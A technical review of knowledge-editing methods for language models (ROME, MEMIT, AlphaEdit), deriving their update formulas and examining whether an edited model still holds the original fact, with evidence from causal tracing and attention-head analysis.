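# Whether Edited Language Models Still Hold the Original Fact, and How Attention Can Bring It Back

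## How a language model recalls a fact and how an edit changes the answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It learns to do this from very large collections of text, and it picks up facts in the process. For example, when OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 is given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", its top prediction is "Seattle". That fact is somewhere in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and there is no entry for the Space Needle that a person could look up and correct.

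Knowledge editing means changing such a fact without training the model again. To make the model answer "Paris", an editor computes a small change to a few of its parameters and adds it to them. People usually edit models because facts go out of date and retraining is expensive, but an edit can just as easily insert something false. The best-known methods nearly always get the model to give the new answer, but their effect on the old one is less clear. A model that answers "Paris" might still contain everything it needs to answer "Seattle".

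Researchers write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. In the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, $s$ is the Space Needle, $r$ is "is located in the city of", and $o$ is Seattle, the original answer. An edit is meant to replace $o$ with a new answer $o^*$, in this case Paris.

### The parts that matter

GPT-2 and most language models since are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, 1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 48 in that model. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position and leaves what was there in the sum:

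$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the vector after layer $l$, $a^{(l)}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, and $m^{(l)}$ is the output of its MLP. The running total is called the residual stream. Because the components' outputs are added together, one component can outweigh another's contribution without removing the parameters that produced it. Much of the dispute about editing concerns this possibility.

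At each position, an attention head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, uses them to mix the tokens' vectors, transforms the mixture with its own matrices and adds the result to the stream. Only attention heads move information between tokens, so whatever the model retrieves about the Space Needle must pass through them to reach the word "of", where the model makes its prediction. Two positions come up constantly in this literature: the last subject position, the final token of "Space Needle", and the last position, the final token of the whole prompt.

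An MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time and has two matrices. The first expands the incoming vector into a longer list of activations, which then passes through a nonlinear function. The second turns that list into the vector the MLP adds to the stream. People who edit models treat the second matrix $W$ as a store of pairs: the list of activations is the key $k$, the output is the value $v$, and looking something up is the multiplication $Wk = v$. One matrix can hold a great many pairs this way, approximately. At the last subject position the key would stand for the Space Needle and the value for some of its properties, the city perhaps among them. (Attention has "keys" and "values" of its own, which are unrelated.)

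### Reading a vector as words

The vectors in the residual stream have no labels, so researchers need a method to interpret them. The most common is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). A transformer's last step multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to a vector from an intermediate layer. In GPT-2, the earliest layers produced nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, and later layers produced the eventual prediction. For a text that broke off at "GPT-3, an aut", one intermediate guess was "oreceptor", and the final prediction was "oregressive".

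The logit lens takes little compute and is often informative, but it can miss information the model carries, and it can show information that later layers don't use. In another of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 correctly repeated the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, yet "plasma" came near the top of the lens's ranking only in the very last layers. The model must have carried the information in a form the lens did not detect. The second error matters more for editing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, stress that the logit lens is correlational. A decoded token shows at most that the information can be recovered from the vector, and the method doesn't test whether later layers use it. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may displace a token that ranks first at layer 10.

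### Recall in three steps

The standard account of how these parts produce "Seattle" comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). They took about 1,200 factual prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly, and a similar number for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They then disabled parts of the computation to see which parts the correct answers depended on.

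Recall begins at the last subject position, where the early MLP layers add information about the subject to the vector. Geva and colleagues measured this by taking the top 50 words under the logit lens and calculating the share that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share came close to 50% in the upper layers. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced it by about 88% on average, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

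Meanwhile, information about the relation ("is located in the city of") moves to the last position. Then, in the middle and upper layers, attention heads at the last position extract the attribute that fits the relation from the subject's vector. Blocking the last position's attention to certain tokens showed this order. When the subject was blocked, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers.

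To find out which component extracts the attribute, Geva and colleagues checked whether the top word in a layer's update to the last position was the model's final answer. In GPT-2 this happened in at least one attention layer for 68.2% of prompts, and in at least one MLP layer for 31.3%. The attention heads do more than copy the top-ranked word from the subject's vector, since the right attribute ranked only around 1,000th there on average just before extraction. Some heads also seem to store facts. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the parameters of some head mapped a token of the subject's name to the attribute. These percentages are rougher because they treat the head as if it acted on raw word vectors instead of the enriched vectors it receives.

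Later work has kept the three-step account in outline but found that the details are more complicated. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it canonical, while noting evidence that several mechanisms add up to produce the answer. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts that depend on a date in four open-weight models. Removing what certain heads take from the last subject position hurt correct predictions, as the three-step account would suggest, but information also passed directly from the date to the last position by a parallel route. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found more than one path through the layers that was sufficient to recall a single fact.

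The emphasis on MLPs may also be partly specific to GPT models. In models based on Qwen, a Chinese family of open-weight models, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contribute more to recall than MLPs at the last subject position. An editing method that changes only MLP weights is therefore better justified in GPT-J than in Qwen.

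### ROME and MEMIT

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one MLP matrix in one layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) chose where to edit using an experiment called causal tracing. The researchers ran a prompt normally, ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, and then repeated the noisy run while restoring a single internal vector to its normal value. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at the last subject position in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention outputs.

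ROME first computes the key by running the model on "Space Needle" after various short random texts and averaging the activations inside the chosen MLP at the last subject position. It then uses an optimiser to find the value, which is the vector that would make "Paris" as probable as possible if the MLP produced it at that position. A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" roughly the same, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. Finally, ROME changes the matrix so that the key returns the new value, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

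No step in this procedure searches for where the model stores "Seattle". The optimiser has to make "Paris" more likely than everything else, and making "Seattle" less likely is one way to do that, but the objective contains no term for whether the old association survives elsewhere. The choice of layer didn't depend on where this particular fact is stored either. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, picked one, and tested whether they could write an arbitrary fact into it. A successful edit shows that the layer can store "Paris", but not whether the model had stored "Seattle" there.

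MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), extends the idea to thousands of facts at once. It computes a target vector for each subject, then spreads the required change over consecutive MLP layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) notes that ROME and MEMIT share an objective and differ mainly in that ROME forces the matrix to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT finds the closest overall fit. MEMIT works far better for large numbers of edits. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, the model gave the requested answer to 96.7% of the edited prompts, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the same edits one after another. According to Barez and colleagues, newer editors such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit have greatly reduced the side effects on the rest of the model.

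### How researchers score an edit

Meng and colleagues published ROME together with CounterFact, a dataset that has become a standard test. Each of its 21,919 records gives a false fact to edit into the model, such as the Space Needle being in Paris, to which the model initially assigns a low probability. Each record also includes rephrasings of the prompt and about ten prompts on neighbouring subjects that share the original answer, which for this edit would be other things in Seattle.

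This gives three scores. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the original on the edited prompt, $P(o^*) > P(o)$. Generalisation is the same share on the rephrasings. Locality is the share of neighbouring prompts on which the original answer remains more probable, as it should. The names vary between papers. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, use "reliability" for efficacy and "generality" for generalisation, and note that others call locality "specificity".

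| Model | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL after ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J after ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The results, in percent, are impressive, and the edits affect text well beyond the edited prompt. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL described Curie as the inventor of the first vaccine. But all three scores measure only the model's outputs, and they require only that the new answer be more probable than the original. An edit from "Seattle" to "Paris" passes if "Paris" gets 40% and "Seattle" gets 35%. The average margins suggest that this low threshold could matter. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer led the original by 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and by 62.7 on the rephrasings, a much larger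 drop than the one in the scores. The margins don't show how much of the new answer's lost probability went back to the original answer and how much went to other words.

An edit also changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. If an edited model names the Space Needle when the prompt begins with Seattle, it is using an association that the edit did not target.

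### Two hypotheses

The edit may overwrite the fact. In that case, no part of the edited model still maps the Space Needle to Seattle, and a clever prompt is no more likely to produce "Seattle" than it would be with a model that had never learned the fact. Alternatively, the edit may add a strong competing route from the Space Needle to Paris and leave the routes to Seattle in place. The model then answers "Paris" because the new route contributes more to the sum at the last position. The new value may even contain a component that lowers the score for "Seattle", which would offset the old association without erasing it. If this second explanation is right, weakening the new route should bring back the old answer.

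Both hypotheses predict excellent scores on CounterFact, so we cannot use those scores to choose between them. The three-step account gives some reason, though not a strong one, to take competition seriously, since ROME changes one matrix while several MLP layers enrich the subject and some attention heads appear to hold facts of their own. But those heads act on the subject's vector, which the edit changes before most of them receive it, so a head that used to extract "Seattle" from that vector may no longer be able to.

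### What "still there" can mean

Much of the confusion in this area comes from using "the fact is still there" for three different findings. It can mean that a prompt can bring out the original answer, that a researcher can decode the answer from the model's hidden states, or that parameters the edit did not change still hold the fact and the model uses them when it answers. Only the third finding contradicts the claim that the edit overwrote the fact, and neither of the first two implies the third.

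*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model edited to change its answer for the President of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completed the ordinary prompt correctly, but it went back to Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came before the prompt. This is a failure of the edit, since users will write questions like that. But the question contains the original answer, and transformers are good at copying from their prompts, as GPT-2 did with "plasma". A model with no stored link between Biden and the presidency could make the same mistake. One way to check would be to put a third name in the question. If the model then gives that name, it is copying.

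*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses a small network to show that a value can be decoded perfectly from a hidden unit that has no effect on the output. The network takes three numbers and has three hidden units. The first computes the sum of the first two numbers, the second computes the sum of all three, and the third repeats the third number. Their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. For the input 2, 3, 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. Setting the first unit to 100 leaves the output at 9 because its weight is zero.

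Larger networks behave this way too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In middle layers, swapping in vectors from another image flipped the prediction, though little could be decoded from them. In the final layer, the count was easy to decode from some vectors, but swapping them no longer changed the prediction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical information from the vectors of BERT, an earlier language model, and found that how well a property could be decoded did not predict how much the model depended on it. So if the logit lens shows "Seattle" at the last subject position of an edited model, the word may be left over from MLP layers below the edited one, and every attention head further up may extract "Paris" anyway.

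To show that the model still uses an unedited store, a researcher has to remove or alter a component that the edit left alone and check whether the probability of "Seattle" changes on a prompt that doesn't contain the word. A change is good evidence for a competing association, but no change is weaker evidence of overwriting than it seems. Barez and colleagues warn that in removal experiments generally, a redundant pathway can preserve the behaviour after the component under study is removed.

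## What a weight edit replaces and what it leaves in the edited matrix

The formulas behind ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit give the edited matrix's output for any key. They are short enough that a reader can calculate by hand, without running a model, how much of the old association an edit removes from that matrix.

### Deriving the ROME update

The keys that the matrix $W$ already stores form the columns of a matrix $K$, and their values form the columns of $V$. ROME assumes that training has made $W$ the least-squares fit to these pairs, meaning that it minimizes the total squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. Then $W$ satisfies $WKK^T = VK^T$. The product $C = KK^T$ is the second-moment matrix of the keys, which describes the directions they tend to point in.

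The edited matrix $W'$ should fit the old pairs as well as possible while returning the new value for the chosen key:

$$\min_{W'} \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k_* = v_*$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$, here a vector, handles the constraint. Setting the derivative to zero gives $W'C = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$. Subtracting $WC = VK^T$ leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$, so $W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T$. Substituting this into the constraint fixes $\Lambda$, and the result is

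$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

Nobody can list the keys that training stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from the keys GPT-2 produces on a sample of Wikipedia text. The assumption that $W$ is a perfect least-squares fit matters little, because *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* derives the same formula with the goal that $W'$ reproduce the outputs of $W$ on the sampled keys, whatever those outputs are. The sample must be large enough for $C$ to have an inverse. A key in GPT-2 XL is 6,400 numbers long, so the sample needs at least 6,400 independent keys, and in practice editors use far more.

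The objective is to change the output for $k_*$ and preserve the outputs for all other keys. It doesn't specify which keys belong to which subject, so the outputs to preserve include those for any other key the model might produce for the Space Needle.

### The share of the edit that other keys receive

Write $r = v_* - Wk_*$ for the change the edit makes at $k_*$. Multiplying the edited matrix by an arbitrary key $k$ gives

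$$W'k = Wk + a(k)\,r, \qquad a(k) = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The second term, $a(k)\,r$, is the edit write, the vector the update adds to the residual stream. It always lies along the same line, and only its size and sign depend on the key. At $k_*$ the share $a(k)$ is 1, the old value cancels, and the matrix returns $v_*$ exactly. For a key with a share of zero, the matrix returns its original output. A negative share pushes the output away from the new answer. Because the matrix processes every token in the text, the edit changes the output wherever a token's key has a nonzero share, even if that token isn't the last one in the subject's name.

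The same equation can be rearranged as

$$W'k = W\big(k - a(k)k_*\big) + a(k)v_*$$

The key $k$ is the sum of a multiple of $k_*$ and a remainder. The edited matrix maps the first part to the same multiple of the new value, and maps the remainder exactly as the old matrix did. The original answer therefore survives at $k$ only if the old matrix already mapped the remainder towards that answer.

In GPT-2 XL, the keys with a share of exactly zero fill 6,399 of the 6,400 dimensions. The edited matrix almost certainly still returns the full old value for at least one of these keys, because it maps 6,400 numbers to 1,600 and so gives the same output for many different keys. This is weak evidence that the model still holds the fact, since there may be no prompt that produces such a key. The update's very low rank makes it a natural target for reversal, and *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via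 Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) tries to undo edits by shrinking singular vectors of the edited weights.

The factor $C^{-1}$ makes $a(k)$ different from ordinary similarity. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive the same coefficient and interpret it as a comparison of the two keys after whitening, which rescales the space so that the keys are equally spread out in every direction. Whitening reduces the weight of directions that most keys share and increases the weight of unusual ones, so two keys can be similar in the raw activations and still have a small $a(k)$. In two Llama models, the angles between different subjects' keys clustered around 90 degrees after whitening but not before.

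### A two-dimensional example

Take $C$ to be the identity matrix, so that whitening does nothing, and let the first coordinate of the output stand for the original answer and the second for the new one:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Before the edit, $Wk_* = (1, 0)$, which is purely the original answer. The required change is $r = (-1, 1)$, and because $k_*$ is the first coordinate axis, only the first column of the matrix changes:

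$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here is what happens to three keys of equal length, which could come from the same subject in three different contexts.

| Key | Share $a(k)$ | Output before | Output after | Larger component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | new answer |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) | new answer |
| (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | (0.76, 0) | (0.48, 0.28) | original answer |

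The second key would pass a test that only checks which answer is stronger, although the original answer keeps two fifths of its strength. At the third key, the original answer is stronger.

The original answer survives because the edit did not change the 0.5 in the second column, which maps the key (0, 1) to the original answer at half strength. If that entry had been 0, the edited matrix would produce none of the original answer for any key. The same update formula can therefore overwrite an association within the matrix or leave a competing one, depending on what $W$ contained before the edit.

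An edit can also make the new answer outscore the original at distant keys without removing any more of the original. If the new value were $(0, 3)$ instead of $(0, 1)$, the third key would give (0.48, 0.84), so the new answer would score higher even though the original answer's component would still be 0.48. Something like this seems to happen in practice. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Keys to Robust Edits* that the values in LLaMA-2 7B were much longer vectors after ROME edits than before. They also argue on theoretical grounds that a value has to be large to work on keys that match $k_*$ poorly, and that large values risk disturbing other subjects.

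Yan and colleagues go further and describe editing as additive, leaving the stored knowledge intact and countering it with a new value. Their argument assumes that the edit doesn't disturb the other keys for the same fact, which they acknowledge is an idealisation. But the ROME formula subtracts a share $a(k)$ of the old value $Wk_*$ and adds the same share of $v_*$. "Additive" is therefore roughly correct for keys with a small $a(k)$ but wrong for $k_*$.

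### Where the replacement is exact

The published method makes the exact replacement at $k_*$, an average of the keys from about 50 random texts, and probably no prompt produces exactly that key. Because $a(k)$ is linear in $k$, the shares for those texts average exactly 1, with some above and some below.

The released code did something slightly different. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, discovered that it used the averaged key in some places in the formula and the key of the plain prompt, $k_o$, in others:

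$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,k_*^T C^{-1}}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_o}$$

Multiplying this by $k_o$ shows that the replacement is exact for the plain prompt but not for the average. Mixing the two keys is also risky because if they match poorly after whitening, the denominator is small and the update becomes very large. This fits the finding that some single edits made the model repeat one word endlessly. Using the same key throughout prevented these collapses.

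Gupta and colleagues compared the two consistent versions over 5,000 separate edits to GPT-2 XL. With the plain prompt's key, 99.7% of edits succeeded on the edited prompt and 88.7% on rephrasings. With the averaged key, the figures were 99.0% and 95.8%. An edit fitted exactly to one prompt works less often on rephrasings than one fitted to the averaged key, as the formula for $a(k)$ would suggest.

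"Exact" here refers to the vector and not to its meaning, since $v_*$ may itself contain traces of "Seattle".

### MEMIT: an approximate fit over several layers

To get its approximate fit, MEMIT minimises a weighted sum of two errors, with the new keys as the columns of $K_1$ and their target values as the columns of $V_1$:

$$\lambda\,\|W'K_0 - WK_0\|^2 + \|W'K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

The first term protects the existing keys $K_0$ and the second fits the new facts. The solution is $W' = W + RK_1^T(\lambda C + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$, where $R = V_1 - WK_1$ and $C$ is now an average over sampled keys instead of a sum. The MEMIT paper gives 15,000 as a typical value of $\lambda$.

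For a single edit in a single layer, this simplifies to ROME's share multiplied by a constant:

$$a_{\text{MEMIT}}(k) = \frac{q}{\lambda + q}\,a(k), \qquad q = k_*^T C^{-1} k_*$$

The constant is always below 1, so some of the old value remains even at $k_*$. With $\lambda = 0.25$ in the two-dimensional example, the constant is 0.8, and the key (1, 0) gives (0.2, 0.8). The key (0.6, 0.8) gives (0.52, 0.48), which favors the original answer again, whereas under ROME it produced the new one. In real models, the difference between MEMIT and ROME appears to be small for single edits. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* restricted both methods to one layer and found nearly identical scores in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. But in Llama-2 7B, the new answer's average lead on rephrasings was 57.8 percentage points with MEMIT and 68.7 with ROME.

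When MEMIT makes many edits at once, the matrix's output for any key changes by a mixture of all the edits, each weighted by how well the key matches that edit's key. The output for a prompt about the Space Needle can therefore include part of an edit about someone's native language.

MEMIT also edits its layers from the bottom up, to move the residual stream after the last of them towards a target vector. In GPT-J, the edit to layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap between the current vector and the target, the edit to layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and so on up to layer 8, where the edit is meant to close the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after each step, because changing one layer alters the inputs of the layers above.

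According to *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), each layer would contribute an equal sixth of the change if every layer hit its target, but one pass often falls short of the intended vector. In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested each layer's share by inserting it directly into that layer's output. The first edited layer's share raised the new answer's probability by less than 0.1, while the last layer's share raised it by nearly 1. Part of this difference comes from the test itself, since the first layer gets a small fraction of the change and the last layer gets all of it. Still, the result suggests that the early layers' shares don't do much by themselves.

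$a(k)$ therefore has a separate share for each edited layer, with that layer's own $k_*$ and $C$. A prompt has to match at several layers to receive the whole edit, and a poor match at layer 3 also changes the keys that layers 4 to 8 receive. MEMIT isn't designed to replace the old value in any one of the lower matrices. At layer 3, the target is the old output plus a sixth of the correction, so a researcher who examined only that layer should expect to find most of the old value still there.

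### AlphaEdit: sparing the preserved keys

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AlphaEdit*, restricts the directions in which the matrix can change. It collects keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts into $K_0$ and looks for directions those keys hardly use. These are the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$ with eigenvalues near zero. Real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the method counts anything up to 0.01. A projection matrix $P$ keeps the part of a key that lies in these directions and discards the rest. The update is $\Delta P$, where $\Delta$ minimises

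$$\|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

The second term keeps the update small, and the third protects $K_p$, the keys of earlier edits. No term for the preserved facts is necessary, since $PK_0 = 0$ means that the update can't affect them. For a first, single edit in one layer, solving this gives

$$a_{\text{Alpha}}(k) = \frac{k_*^T P k}{1 + k_*^T P k_*}$$

The share is zero for every preserved key, or close to zero given the cut-off. At $k_*$ it is again below 1.

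This is good for unrelated facts, but the projection doesn't distinguish unrelated keys from other keys for the edited subject. Suppose (0.28, 0.96) in the two-dimensional example were a preserved key. AlphaEdit would leave its output at (0.76, 0), the original answer at full strength. Ignoring the penalty on size, the share at (0.6, 0.8) would fall from 0.6 to about 0.37, and the original answer would win there too. So if the Wikipedia sample includes a context where the model recalls "Seattle", AlphaEdit protects the association the user wants to change.

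The guarantee covers only keys in the directions of the sample, and real prompts also produce keys outside those directions. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. Locality fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, close to the figure in the original paper. Locality wouldn't have changed if every neighbouring prompt had received exactly zero share of the edits at all its tokens. Performance remained steady up to about 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000.

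### The keys that real prompts produce

How much any of this matters depends on the values $a(k)$ takes in ordinary use, which is an empirical question. The architecture answers some of it. Attention only looks backwards, so the key at the last subject position depends on the subject's name and the text before it, and on nothing after it. "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and "The Space Needle was built in" produce the same key there and receive the same edit write. A rephrasing can weaken the write at that position only by changing the name or putting different words in front of it. This complicates the example of the edited model that went back to Biden after a question naming Biden. The question gave the model a word to copy, but it may also have changed the key. (Researchers have since measured falls in the edit write under prefixes trained to bring back the original answer.)

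Yan and colleagues measured the shares for 100 CounterFact records at layer 5 of LLaMA-2. With an unrelated 512-token passage in the context, the shares ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9. When they rephrased the subject, as in "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", or shuffled its tokens, most shares were below 0.4 and some were no higher than for random keys.

The edits' success rates followed the same order. ROME edits to LLaMA-2 7B made the new answer the top prediction in 100% of cases on the original prompt, about 90% with the long passage, about 62% with a rephrased subject and 13% with a shuffled one. The 62% is higher than shares under 0.4 might suggest, possibly because the edited values are large. These tests don't show whether the model predicted the original answer or something else when the edit failed. With a shuffled name, it may not have recognised the subject at all.

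The depth of the edit probably matters too. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), the average cosine similarity between a subject's keys in the original and rephrased prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. ROME edits in higher layers also generalised worse. The similarity figures are calculated without whitening, so they are only a rough indication of $a(k)$.

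Translation changes the key more drastically. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama 3.1 8B in English and computed the shares for the same facts in other languages. The share peaked at about 0.4 for German, near layer 12, and stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu. After AlphaEdit edits to CounterFact facts, the new answer was more probable than the original in 97% of cases in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi and 54% in Urdu. Even with a share of 1, the edit would have written the wrong vector, because the change needed to produce the new answer in the other language pointed largely in a different direction from $r$.

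Keys for different subjects should have shares near zero, and most do. Hu and colleagues compared 128 subjects in several models and found that the shares peaked sharply at zero, especially in larger models. But in the first layer of GPT-J, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had a share of 1.00, so an edit to one in that layer would apply in full to the other. An editor wants large shares for everything that refers to the subject and small ones for everything else, but the model's keys don't follow that pattern.

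Even if the share $a(k)$ were 1 for every mention of the Space Needle, that would guarantee the full change only in the edited matrix's output. If an earlier MLP also adds something of "Seattle" to the residual stream, the edit does not remove that contribution. The optimiser found $v_*$ with all the other layers running, so $v_*$ is strong enough to outweigh them at $k_*$. At another key $k$, the edit adds only a share $a(k)$ of that change, while the other layers may still contribute "Seattle" at full strength.

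## Where else in the network the original fact may be held

ROME and MEMIT change MLP matrices in a narrow band of layers, so how much of "Seattle" could remain elsewhere depends on how much of the fact was held outside that band before the edit. Researchers have tried to measure this in unedited models, mostly with causal tracing.

### Tracing one fact at a time

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit from tracing results averaged over many facts, and an average can hide a lot of variation between facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran causal tracing on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and recorded, for each fact, which layers brought back most of the right answer's probability.

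For a substantial fraction of the facts, the effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. (Hase and colleagues number the layers from 1, so their layers 4 to 9 are layers 3 to 8 in MEMIT.) The position of a peak depends partly on the method, because restoring more layers at once moves the peaks away from the first and last layers. Hase and colleagues also took the largest effect over all tokens, so some of the late peaks may come from the last token rather than the subject.

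Layers 1 to 3 run before an edit at layer 6, so whatever they wrote about Seattle is still in the residual stream. Layers 16 to 20 keep their weights but receive a changed vector, and tracing the original model can't tell us whether they would still produce "Seattle" from it. (Layers this late also matter for questions that chain two facts together.)

Hase and colleagues then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If editing worked by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layers that store it. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the score was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing results increased this to 94.8%.

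These figures are less decisive than they look because ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left very little variation for tracing to explain. But the conclusion also holds on harder measures. On rephrased prompts, where the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, tracing added 2.4 percentage points. For edits that directly lowered the probability of the original answer, where knowing the fact's location should be most useful, tracing added about 0.1 points with ROME. Selecting the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers didn't help much either.

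They hypothesize that information about a subject builds up over many layers, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others have accumulated, even if that layer contributed little. They leave this for others to test. The hypothesis fits well with the idea of a competing association, but the experiment doesn't show that the old association survives. An edit at a layer that never held "Seattle" might still change the subject's vector so much that later layers can't recover the word. The experiment does confirm that a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the fact.

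### What later tracing studies add

Tracing may not give a stable location even for a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which introduces a tool for exploring edits, traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". A third wording gave layer 12. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14.

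These are only a handful of examples. In the first pair, both prompts begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so the vectors and MLP outputs at the subject are identical. The difference between layers 16 and 20 must come from how the rest of the prompt uses the subject's vectors, so the traced layer can't simply be where the model stores the fact.

Tracing results are more stable when averaged over many facts. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared ordinary language models with models that fill in masked words in any order. In all four of their main models, tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject position. Edits worked best in a range of layers that overlapped with the traced ones but did not exactly match them, and Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them out. Tracing therefore seems to identify roughly the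 right region for facts in general, but to provide little information about any particular fact.

Many researchers still think MLPs are the main place where models store facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) calls the evidence for this strong, citing studies that interpret MLPs and studies that edit them. The editing studies deserve less weight after Hase and colleagues' result. Better evidence comes from experiments that remove parts of the network, such as those in which Geva and colleagues zeroed early MLP layers.

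### Facts in the weights of attention heads

Geva and colleagues' evidence that some heads hold facts of their own comes from reading the heads' weights directly. A head transforms each vector it attends to with a value matrix and then an output matrix, whose product is a single matrix $W_{VO}$. Placing this product between two copies of the model's word-vector matrix $E$ gives

$$G = E^T W_{VO} E$$

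which has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The row for a token shows which words the head would promote if it attended to that token's raw word vector. Geva and colleagues counted a mapping as present if the right attribute was among the top ten entries in the row of any token in the subject's name. The mappings behind the 30.2% figure for GPT-2 were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the most frequently used heads held hundreds of them.

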